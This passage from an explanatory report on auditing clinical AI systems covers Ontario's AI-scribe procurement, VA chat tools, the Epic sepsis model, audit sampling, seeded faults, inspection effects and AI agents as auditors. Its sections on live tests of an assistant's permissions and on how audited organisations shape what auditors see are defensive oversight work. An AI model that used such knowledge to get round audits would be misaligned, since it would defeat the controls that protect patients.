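| (of which threat and privacy assessments) | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note templates, multiple speakers and languages | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
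| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

A vendor could earn more than twice as many points for accepting the contract unchanged as for writing accurate notes. Because no criterion in the second stage had a minimum score, a vendor with zero for accuracy, security and bias could still have collected 407 points, 36 more than it needed. The auditors present this as a possibility and don't report that any approved vendor scored so badly.

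The security documents were also incomplete. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted none of the outside evidence that Supply Ontario had asked for, such as a security certificate or a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. Five submitted no threat or privacy assessments.

The auditors showed that Supply Ontario approved the 20 vendors without seeing these documents. The vendors may have had them, since all 20 declared that they did and the rules allowed bidders to give a date for supplying them later. When a SOC 2 report arrived, evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They also took the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. They asked each vendor to describe its controls for bias but did not ask for test results.

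### The government's reply

The auditors made five recommendations on scribes to Supply Ontario. It accepted four and part of the fifth, but some of its promises are weaker than what the auditors asked for.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy, and set minimum scores | Rejects the new weights, accepts minimum scores |
| Adopt good practice from elsewhere, and make scribes require users to confirm that they have reviewed each note | Will follow the Ontario privacy commissioner's guidelines, and will study whether mandatory confirmation is feasible |
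| Obtain outside security reports every year and before any software purchase, and check their content | Has put yearly reports into all current scribe contracts, will assess requiring them before purchase "where feasible", and will evaluate them fully |
| Require evidence of bias testing, or test for bias itself | Will require vendors' test results |
| Require live demonstrations | Will "consider" them |

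Supply Ontario defends the weights by arguing that the first stage's mandatory requirements and the second stage's points are adequate together. This would be reasonable if someone had checked that vendors met the requirements, but vendors only had to declare that they did. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores, which would fix more than new weights would. Unless it also expands the test, though, whether a vendor meets a minimum for accuracy would still depend on two recordings.

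HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, as saying that the errors arose during the province's review of the scribes, not while doctors were using them. He is right, but his reply doesn't explain why these 20 vendors made the list despite the errors. He cites no measurements from clinics, and neither he nor the auditors can say how often the same products name the wrong drug in a real patient's note.

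After approval, the main safeguard was the doctor's review of each note. OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to review every note, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. The auditors recommend requiring this confirmation, which would leave a record, but because of automation bias, a doctor may still confirm a note without noticing that it lists the wrong drug. The auditors also point to England, where NHS guidance tells organisations to use only scribes registered as class I medical devices. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because manufacturers of class I devices generally assess their own compliance.

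According to Legal 500's *Part 2* (2026), the privacy commissioner and the Ontario Human Rights Commission recommend keeping enough documentation to justify AI-assisted decisions and, where necessary, to reconstruct what a system did. None of the auditors' five recommendations would have Supply Ontario check for this documentation. But if Supply Ontario writes the principle into its contracts, a hospital could require a scribe vendor to show in a drill that it can reconstruct what its system did.

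Nobody outside the government has yet verified its progress. The Auditor General of Ontario announced in *Ontario Auditor General Releases Four Special Reports* (2026) that her office would follow up in two years, around May 2028. *Ontario auditor general releasing annual report on subway routes, animal welfare* (Jones and Casey, 2026) lists the six main audits in the December 2026 annual report, and none is about AI.

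### What Ontario's public servants did with AI websites

Another part of the audit concerns data leaving government offices rather than hospitals. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 public servants visited some 400 AI websites from work devices. Microsoft's security software scored 244 of these sites five or less out of ten, a level the Auditor General of Ontario treats as unsafe. The ministry in charge could see which sites people visited, but had no controls to monitor or stop uploads of documents such as health cards or contracts.

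The government had approved one generative AI site, Microsoft Copilot Chat, which accounted for only 6% of staff's use of such sites. In the default browser, staff were signed in automatically and Microsoft could not train on what they typed. They could lose that protection if they opened the site in Chrome or Firefox without signing in to a work account.

A hospital could have the same governance gap after approving a chat tool and telling its board the tool doesn't reuse data. An auditor would have to test it in every browser on the hospital's computers. The ministry says it has blocked high-risk sites since the audit, but the auditors have not verified this.

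### Chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In October 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General began a review of generative AI in the VA's national network of hospitals and clinics. It considered one problem urgent enough to publish early. *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a January memorandum, warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The office gave the details in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

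VA lets staff enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in part of a chart, adds an instruction and may copy the answer into the patient's record. VA can't measure how often this happens. The inspectors found an internal app where staff had shared 135 instructions for the tools. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising. The instructions show what some clinicians want from the tools, but not how many use them.

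VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classes as "high-impact". Federal policy therefore requires testing before launch, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight. VA did not class the chat tools as high-impact, so they had none of these safeguards, even though clinicians were using them for much the same work.

VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and considered users responsible for the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a chart. The leaders also cited a federal instruction to remove needless bureaucracy. This objection has some merit, since no central office could test every question that staff might ask a chat tool. But writing a visit note is a specific task that VA already tests in its scribe, and the same instruction requires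 safeguards in proportion to the risk. An inventory organized by function rather than product would have listed the chat tools and the scribe together under note writing.

The inspectors searched for any mention of AI in VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. They found none.

This result is very weak evidence about whether the tools have harmed anyone. The reporting form had no category for AI, and a safety manager might file a case under the patient's injury without knowing that a chat tool had played a part. VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but the form is part of a platform shared with the Department of Defense, and nobody had formally decided on the request. The AI teams had introduced the chat tools for clinical use without coordinating with the Center.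 The Center's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the office responsible for digital health.

VA also cannot identify which records staff created with AI. If a note contains the wrong dose and a patient is injured, an investigator can see who signed the note but not whether the doctor typed the dose or pasted it from VA GPT. HL7's proposed AI label would not solve this on its own, because the record system does not distinguish pasted text from typed text. The investigator would need the chat tool's log, with times and users that match the note.

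The inspectors worked mainly from interviews and documents. They did not measure errors in VA's notes or describe an injured patient. They cite a study by Asgari and colleagues that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5% in AI-written clinical notes. In that study, 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to affect care if nobody corrected them. Those rates come from other software and can't be applied to VA's tools.

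VA's head of health accepted two of the three recommendations and the third in principle, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. VA plans to define permitted clinical uses, test the tools for them, train staff to report AI-related events and add an AI category to the reporting form. That category will help only where staff already suspect AI was involved. VA also promises "transparency mechanisms" but doesn't specify whether they will mark AI-written text in the chart.

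Neither tool could search the web during the review, but VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can. Web search sends queries outside VA, and the inspectors report no test of whether those queries could contain patient details.

### The Epic sepsis model and late outcomes

The best-known outside check of a clinical AI system in use is older, and it measured accuracy rather than controls. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

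At the alert threshold studied, Epic's sepsis model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed another 1,709 cases, or 67% of all stays with sepsis. Given one random stay with sepsis and one without, it would have scored the sepsis stay higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on this measure.

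The 2021 figures for Epic's sepsis model came from one health system, and a different threshold would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the 2021 figures shouldn't be cited as the current model's performance. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues reported that, on Michigan data, the model did little better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent performance may have come from data that existed because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

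Many hospitals were using the model before anyone outside Epic had published a validation on this scale. A hospital that has to wait for outcomes may not notice for months if accuracy later declines.

Suppose a score that predicts readmission within 30 days catches 70% of readmissions until the end of October and only 50% from 1 November. In early January, the hospital has complete outcomes for patients discharged up to the end of November. A dashboard that shows a three-month average will then report about 63%, which reflects only a third of the drop two months after it began. The dashboard may also count patients without a recorded readmission as not readmitted. Each readmitted patient the score missed then looks like a correct prediction until the readmission record arrives.

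Changes in the input data or the number of alerts are visible the same day, so they can prompt the hospital to check the model before the outcomes are complete.

### How far anyone has tried the four tests

Sorted under the four tests, the public evidence is thin, and much of it is about missing documents.

| Test | Closest public evidence | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Data separation | Ontario accepted vendors' declarations about where data are stored, and approved five without threat or privacy assessments | Whether patients' data mix, and whether vendors delete or reuse them |
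| Reconstruction | VA can't identify which records staff created with AI | Whether staff can rebuild one real decision from their records |
| Network containment | Ontario's logs of AI websites; US inspectors' simulated attacks on a hospital's general IT | Whether a clinical AI system can reach an address that isn't on its list |
| Authority limits | Ontario's scribes didn't enforce a sign-off; an outside team attacked Utah's prescribing system | Which limits the software enforces, and how many planted errors doctors catch |

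Reconstruction has the clearest negative result, because VA fails at the first step. In a January 2026 survey by the market research company Black Book, 76% of respondents also reported gaps in audit trails. This commercial survey deserves much less weight than the VA inspectors' findings, because respondents were describing their own organisations and could report a gap, or the absence of one, without ever having tried to reconstruct a case.

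Utah has published more than most about authority limits, but it describes no test of the permissions behind them.

Almost no published work has tested data separation or network containment on clinical AI systems in use. The marker experiments described earlier took place in laboratory settings, no audit uncovered the transcription tool at the Ontario hospital, and Maiti reports no test of the network barriers around the nine agents.

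Hospitals and vendors may well run such tests privately, and they have good reasons not to publish a weakness before they have fixed it. But a hospital that finds three misplaced markers among 20 invented patients has no published results from comparable systems with which to judge whether that is typical. A vendor that promises complete separation also cannot cite an independent test that a similar product has passed.

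## Designing audits that can detect gaps

Because few published results are available for comparison, a hospital has to judge an audit by its design. A pass is good evidence of sound governance only if a badly governed system would probably have failed the same audit.

### Tests that a badly governed system would fail

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the example hospital does or doesn't keep its assistant from signing orders. The auditor opens the AI policy and finds the sentence "A clinician approves every medication order". Perhaps 95% of well-governed hospitals have a sentence like this, but so do 90% of badly governed ones, because anyone can copy it from a template. With these invented figures, finding the sentence raises the probability of good governance from 50% to only 51%:

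0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Suppose a tester sends a signing command from the assistant's account and the record system rejects it. If 95% of well-governed hospitals and only 10% of badly governed ones would pass this test, the same calculation gives a 90% chance that the hospital is well governed.

The table compares four ways to check the claim that the assistant can't sign orders. In a live test, someone has the running software try something it shouldn't be able to do, usually in a test copy with the same permissions as the real one.

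| Method | What the auditor does | How a badly governed hospital could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads the policy and the vendor's contract | Someone copied the policy from a template |
| Interview | Asks the administrator what the assistant's account may do | She describes the settings she chose last year, before an upgrade changed them |
| Record sampling | Checks who signed 59 past orders | The assistant could sign orders, but nothing has made it try yet |
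| Live test | Has a tester send the signing command | The test copy has stricter permissions than the live system |

Document review is still a good place to start, because it can show that a control is missing. If the contract doesn't cover reusing data, the hospital has no contractual control to test. Interviews can show the auditor where to look, since an engineer may mention a shared account that appears in no document. Record sampling works well for checking what staff and software do every day, such as whether the logs are complete. It can't reveal a dangerous permission that nobody has used, so the auditor needs a live test to find one.

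### How many cases to draw

As in the marker test, the chance of seeing no fault in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of faulty cases. Setting this equal to 1 − *c*, where *c* is the desired confidence of drawing at least one faulty case, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case with a given fault, an auditor needs to sample 59 cases if the fault occurs in 5% of cases, and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

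A hospital that runs one proof drill a month examines 12 cases a year, and so has only a 46% chance of encountering a fault that affects 5% of cases. Drills are much better at finding faults that affect every case, such as the missing build identifier in the dispute over the antibiotic. A hospital can combine a few full drills with a quick check of 59 orders, where staff look only for the stored request, the raw output and the build identifier.

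The formula assumes the cases are chosen at random. A sample isn't random if the department head picks it or if staff leave out charts that are hard to find. The auditor should number the orders in the pharmacy's list and use a random number generator to choose the sample.

It also assumes that the cases are independent, so that a fault in one doesn't make a fault in the next more likely. In hospitals this is often false. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, planned a Danish trial on the assumption that ratings from the same hospital would have a correlation of 0.01, which means they would hardly resemble one another. The correlation they found was 0.11. Suppose an auditor draws 60 orders, 12 from each of five clinics, and orders from the same clinic are as alike as those ratings. The sample is then worth only about 27 independent orders:

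60 / (1 + (12 − 1) × 0.11) ≈ 27

The chance of detecting a fault that affects 5% of cases falls from 95% to roughly 75%. Spreading the sample over more clinics, doctors and weeks reduces this drop.

The third assumption is that the population is much larger than the sample. When it isn't, the auditor needs fewer cases. If a clinic signed only 100 of the assistant's orders last month and five were faulty, a sample of 45 would be enough for 95% confidence.

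Auditors can easily read too much into a sample with no faults. If 2% of orders are faulty, an auditor who samples 59 still has a 30% chance of finding none. One faulty order in 59 gives only a rough estimate of how common the fault is, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 9%. To learn whether the fault affects dozens of patients or thousands, the auditor has to draw a larger sample or search the logs for the same pattern.

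A simple random sample may also contain very few dangerous cases. If a tenth of the assistant's orders are for high-risk drugs such as blood thinners, a sample of 59 will include about six of them. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes sampling at random within each level of clinical risk and reviewing every case of certain serious types. The proposal is for auditing AI scribes' transcripts, but the same method works for orders. The auditor draws 59 orders for high-risk drugs and 59 others, then adds every order that preceded an emergency admission.

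### Measuring what the auditors miss

A sample of 59 is enough only if the auditors recognise every fault in front of them. Audit sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real faults in the examined cases that they find. Each case then leads to a finding with probability *s* × *p*, so the formula becomes

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *s* × *p*)

To estimate *s*, someone outside the audit team plants known defects, called seeded faults, in the test copy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a theoretical argument by Rahman for the same idea, that whoever hires an auditor should secretly change something and see whether the auditor reports it. The auditors shouldn't know how many faults there are or where they are. They should also examine plenty of sound material, because otherwise an auditor who called everything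 faulty would get a perfect score.

If the auditors find 14 of 20 seeded faults, their sensitivity is about 70%, with a 95% interval from roughly 48% to 85%. The required sample then rises from 59 cases to 85, or to 124 if their sensitivity is at the lower end of that interval.

The overall detection rate can hide a weakness in finding one kind of fault. The 20 faults might consist of five misplaced patient markers, five missing log entries, five unlisted connections and five spare permissions. If the auditors find all the markers and log entries, three of the connections and one of the permissions, they have found 14 of the 20 but would miss most permission faults in a real audit. Five faults of each kind are too few for a precise estimate, but finding only one of the five permission faults is reason enough to bring in someone who knows the record system's permissions.

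Seeded faults also make auditors look more sensitive than they are if real faults are harder to see. The person who plants them tends to choose defects that are easy to describe, and may have learned about faults from the same checklist as the auditors. Real faults often occur only when several conditions are met at once, and the physicians in the Waymark experiment missed most of the violations that depended on six conditions. If the auditors' true sensitivity is 35% rather than 70%, reviewing 85 cases gives them a 78% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of cases, not the 95% they report.

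| Share of faulty cases | Cases needed if auditors find every fault | If they find 70% | If they find 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 85 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 170 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 855 |

One way to test an audit is to plant faults copied from real incidents, such as an AI scribe recording a father's illness as the patient's own. Another is to have two auditors examine the same real cases separately. If the second finds ten faults and the first found six of those ten, the first auditor's sensitivity is about 60%. This estimate uses real faults, but it's too high if both auditors miss the same difficult ones.

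### Totals and minimum marks

An auditor who adds up test scores to reach a decision can approve a system that fails one test completely. For example, a hospital might award up to 25 points for each of the four tests and approve any system with at least 75. An assistant with full marks for data separation, reconstruction and network containment would pass with no points for authority limits, even if it could sign prescriptions. Ontario's scoring of AI scribes had the same flaw.

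So does a security score for clinical prediction models in Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*. It combines four results, each between 0 and 1:

Score = 100 × (0.35*r* + 0.25*m* + 0.20*k* + 0.20*b*)

Here *r* measures how well the model stays accurate when its inputs are changed slightly in ways meant to mislead it, and *m* measures how well it resists attempts to discover whose records it was trained on. Calibration, *k*, measures whether predicted risks match how often the event happens, and *b* measures how far a patient's data have to change before the prediction flips. A score of 80 or more gets the best verdict, "production".

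A model that gets zero for calibration and full marks for everything else scores exactly 80, which is enough to pass. One model in the study, which predicted deaths in intensive care, got zero for calibration because its predicted risks differed from the actual death rates by 33.5 percentage points on average. Its other marks brought its total to only 55.6. With full marks on everything else, it would have passed even though its risk estimates could badly mislead a doctor.

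Setting a minimum mark for each safety criterion prevents strengths elsewhere from making up for a dangerous failure. Konrad and colleagues' rule of taking the lowest of six conditions is a strict version. In the Danish accreditation programme that Ehlers and colleagues studied, a hospital's accreditation status could change if it did not consistently meet any one of eight safety standards. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) describes a milder version for American nursing homes, in which a home with one star for its health inspection can get at most two stars overall, however good its staffing.

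Each minimum mark added to an audit makes a sound system more likely to fail. If a sound system has a 5% chance of missing each minimum, independently of the others, 19% of sound systems will fail an audit with four minimums and 40% will fail one with ten. A hospital should therefore set minimum marks only where a failure could hurt someone or expose patients' data, and use the other results to decide what to improve.

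The risk of a sound system failing by chance also depends on the kind of test. If the record system accepts a signing command from the assistant's account, the AI system should fail, because bad luck doesn't explain that result. But a drill can miss its deadline because the one engineer who knows the archive was ill that week, and 12 doctors can do badly in a simulation by chance. For such results, the hospital can allow one repeat with fresh cases. This reduces a sound system's risk of failing a criterion from 5% to 0.25%, but a badly governed system that had a 10% chance of passing now has a 19% chance.

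### Behaviour during an inspection

People work differently when inspectors are in the building. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected without notice between 2008 and 2012. It compared 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after.

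Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower during inspections (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, it fell from 6.41% to 5.93%, an adjusted difference of 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74). Both intervals come close to zero, but the overall drop was larger than 99.5% of those found when the researchers randomly reshuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times.

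*Under Scrutiny*, Miller's Harvard Medical School article about the study, reports that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left. The effect also didn't seem to come from the things inspectors check, since infection rates, for example, stayed the same. The researchers suspect that staff were more alert, but they couldn't test this. If they are right, making an inspection unannounced isn't enough to let inspectors see an ordinary week, because staff become more alert once they arrive.

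Chen and Dillender found a more deliberate response in nursing homes, whose inspections are officially unannounced. On the peak day, homes added an average of 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of nurse assistants' work. Admissions fell by 9%, and temporary discharges, mostly to hospitals, rose by 4%. Nearly all of this reversed as soon as the inspection ended. Even so, staying in a home with an above-average inspection rating lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by an estimated 0.8 percentage points. These results, from a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, suggest that an inspection can rank homes correctly while making all of them look too good. A governance audit needs more than a ranking, because a hospital can rank above its neighbors and still have an AI assistant that is able to sign orders.

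The best experiment on advance notice found no effect. Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned 12 Danish hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. They gave every hospital a date for a closing meeting and let it assume that the inspectors would come just before it, but the inspectors visited the unannounced group about three months early. Across 16,202 ratings, the unannounced visits found full compliance 0.6 percentage points less often, with an interval from 2.5 points less to 1.3 points more. But the results were confidential and couldn't affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare. The trial is therefore weak evidence about audits with money or reputation at stake.

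Australia has required hospital assessments at around 48 hours' notice since July 2023. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing study of the effects at two hospitals and calls the existing evidence thin. It lists tactics that short notice is supposed to make harder, such as putting the most compliant staff on duty, befriending the assessors and arranging the timetable to steer them away from problems.

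Even the value of accreditation as a signal is disputed. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and Feyman, 2018) found no significant difference in deaths from medical conditions between accredited hospitals and those that state inspectors had surveyed instead. The American College of Surgeons (2019) objected that the groups were too different to compare, because the accredited group included 216 major teaching hospitals and the other had none. The objection is fair, but it leaves open whether accreditation works.

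For a clinical AI system, the auditor can avoid much of the problem by examining decisions that staff made before they knew about the audit. Taking more care during the audit won't fill in a build identifier missing from a November order, and a hash chain can reveal attempts to alter the log. Surprise matters more for tests of people's reactions, such as the network probe and the Saturday evening suspension. Permission tests need less secrecy, because patients are safer if an administrator removes the assistant's unneeded permissions the night before, provided that the auditor checks again later.

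### Who picks the cases, prepares the outputs and pays

An organisation that wants to look good can choose what the auditor sees, which is easier than working harder for a week. The auditor should therefore choose the cases and collect the evidence directly wherever possible. The auditor can run the test cases through an ordinary doctor's account in the test copy of the assistant, rather than letting the vendor run them, as Ontario did with its AI scribes. When only the vendor's staff can run a search, the auditor can watch on a shared screen. The hospital has to secure this access in its contract, because a vendor has no reason to grant it once an audit is going badly.

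Paying the auditor gives an organisation another kind of influence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For half the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

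Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal limit. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, and the factories cut their pollution. The same audit firms reported more honestly when they worked under the new rules, so the difference wasn't due to better auditors. Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the contribution of each one is unknown. According to 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, the regulator then began changing its rules to make audits independent.

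Gujarat's old audit system already had strict rules. Auditors needed qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them. A public register of AI auditors, like the one proposed in California, would be the same kind of safeguard that failed in Gujarat. Hospitals' auditors may be more honest than the factories' auditors were, but a vendor that chooses and pays whoever writes its security report has the same influence over the result as the factories had.

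Misrai and colleagues propose an independent audit within hospitals that would use scribe transcripts to check whether doctors' decisions followed clinical guidelines, for example whether a surgeon discussed alternatives to an operation. A quality committee or a panel of peers would do the audit instead of the doctors' managers. If two reviewers disagreed, a third independent reviewer would examine the case, and doctors could contest a finding before it went on record. The hospital could not use the results in disciplinary proceedings unless it followed a separate formal process. Misrai and colleagues present this as a policy argument, supported only by a small pilot that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

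They would audit doctors rather than AI systems, but several of their rules apply to both. Reviewers should use the guideline in force on the day of the consultation. Likewise, an auditor should judge an order from November against the permissions and versions approved for November. Reviewers should also be able to answer "insufficient information" instead of only pass or fail. If six of 59 orders get this answer, the auditor has effectively examined 53, and the chance of having encountered a fault that affects 5% of orders drops to 93%. If the hospital has claimed that it keeps complete records, the six orders also count against that claim.

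Immediately deleting the audio of a consultation protects privacy, but nobody can then check whether the transcript was right. Misrai and colleagues suggest keeping the audio for a short, fixed period with restricted access. An auditor of an AI scribe also needs the audio to be kept, because a note can match its transcript perfectly and still contain the wrong drug if the software transcribed the doctor's words incorrectly.

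### AI agents as auditors

Eniolade's study, published in July 2026, tested whether AI agents could carry out a technical security audit without help. Each agent received a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions, and could work only by typing commands into an isolated computer. It had to write programs for the four measurements in the security score, calculate the total and save a report within 40 commands. The instructions gave the formula and an outline of each method, but no working code.

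The six versions of the task combined two datasets, one on breast tumours and one on deaths in intensive care, with three types of model. Three AI models each did every version three times, making 54 runs. Eniolade gave full marks if the total was within 5 points of the reference answer and each component was within 0.10.

| Model | Runs with full marks | Average commands per run | Cost of 18 runs |
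|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

GPT-4o ended five runs without submitting a report and submitted an empty file in another. In the seventh failed run, it got all four components right but reported a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. The wrong total is the most worrying error because someone could copy a plausible number into a board paper without noticing the mistake, whereas a missing report would be obvious. The study used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these failures are weak evidence about current models.

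The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the agents followed a set procedure and didn't have to discover a fault that nobody had described. The tolerance was also loose for low values. One model's reference score for resisting hostile changes was 0.004, and an agent could have reported 0.104 and still received full credit, although none did. Eniolade also created the security score, and nobody has independently reviewed it.

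One of the measurements may not be informative either. Some of the clinical models got a perfect score for resisting hostile changes. Eniolade acknowledges that these models may be robust, or that the attack may have failed to find a harmful direction because it relied on a simpler substitute model. If the attack failed, a vulnerable model would have got a perfect score too.

The study didn't cover any of the four governance tests, but it suggests that agents could take over well-defined technical audit work, such as comparing thousands of network connections with a map, recalculating a hash chain, or checking every order for missing log entries instead of a sample of 59. The hospital can measure an agent's sensitivity with seeded faults, as it would for a person, and should have someone recalculate any total. Like the assistant, the agent needs limits, including a separate read-only account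 and no connection to the vendor it is auditing.

People still need to judge whether an omission matters or whether a doctor had a good reason to depart from a guideline. Misrai and colleagues warn that reviewers who see an automated flag first may accept it too readily. Reviewers could record their own verdict before they see the agent's.

### Small hospitals and shared audits

A small hospital needs almost as large a sample as a big one. At ten minutes per order, checking 59 orders takes about ten hours, whether the hospital has 40 beds or 1,000. If a small hospital has two IT employees, they probably also configured the assistant, so they can't audit it independently. Misrai and colleagues accept that full independence isn't always possible. At a minimum, they want different people to do the work and check it, with declared conflicts of interest, members from several professions, written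 procedures and a right of appeal.

Hospitals that use the same assistant can share much of the audit work. One team can test the vendor's storage, deletion and outgoing connections on behalf of 30 customers, so the vendor doesn't have to host 30 separate visits. Sharing results also makes rare faults easier to detect. If a fault occurs in 5% of drills, one hospital with a monthly drill has a 46% chance of seeing it in a year. Five hospitals with the same software version would run 60 drills between them and have a 95% chance. Sharing works only for faults in the shared software. Each hospital still has to test the permissions of the assistant's account, its own firewall and its doctors' attention, because these differ from place to place.

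A shared service could also adopt the Gujarat arrangement. The hospitals would pay into a common fund, the service would assign auditors at random, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests. But if one firm audits every hospital in a region, it may miss the same problems at all of them, and its access to so many record systems makes it an attractive target for attackers. The service should therefore rotate firms and close the auditors' accounts after each audit.

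A small hospital that can't join such a service can begin with the tests that take the least time and could reveal the most harm. A tester can send the forbidden commands in an afternoon, and an engineer can try the network probe in an hour. A yearly drill, with a pharmacist from a neighbouring hospital reading the file, will reveal any record that is always missing. The hospital could read the neighbour's file in return.

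### Owners, deadlines and retests

After an audit finds a gap, the hospital still has to close it. Chen and Dillender examined 14 kinds of citation that inspectors issue to nursing homes for breaking quality standards. Some led to lasting improvements, but those with vaguer criteria and lower fines had little effect. This supports writing down exactly what has to change, although the comparison doesn't prove that vagueness was the cause. Every gap should have one named owner, a deadline and a retest by someone other than the owner. The hospital also needs a temporary measure to protect patients until the repair is ready.

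| Gap | Owner | Temporary measure | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's log lacks the build identifier | Integration engineer | The gateway stores each complete response | 30 days | A new drill and a check of 59 orders signed after the repair |
| The gateway contacts an unlisted company | Head of network security | The firewall blocks the address | 14 days to find out what the company received | A surprise probe and 30 more days of traffic records |
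| The assistant can change an order that a doctor has opened | Administrator who sets permissions | The assistant drafts notes only | 7 days | The same command, now and after the next upgrade |
| Doctors correct only 60% of planted errors | Head of outpatient medicine | A pharmacist checks all orders for high-risk drugs | 90 days | A new simulation with different errors |

The retest has to be as demanding as the test that found the gap. If a fault affected 5% of orders, the next order would be sound 95% of the time even without a repair. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that persists at that rate, the auditor needs another 59 orders, all signed after the repair, or 85 if the check detects only 70% of faulty orders. For a permission that the system either enforces or doesn't, repeating the command once is enough until the software changes.

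A repair that passes a retest soon after an audit may not last. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, a systematic review, describes a study by Devkaran and O'Farrell that followed 23 quality measures through an accreditation cycle. Compliance dropped immediately after the inspection but didn't keep falling. The auditor should return unannounced a few months later and repeat the tests the hospital failed. If a deadline passes without a successful retest, the hospital should withdraw the relevant permission and return the assistant to drafting notes until someone can show that the repair works.
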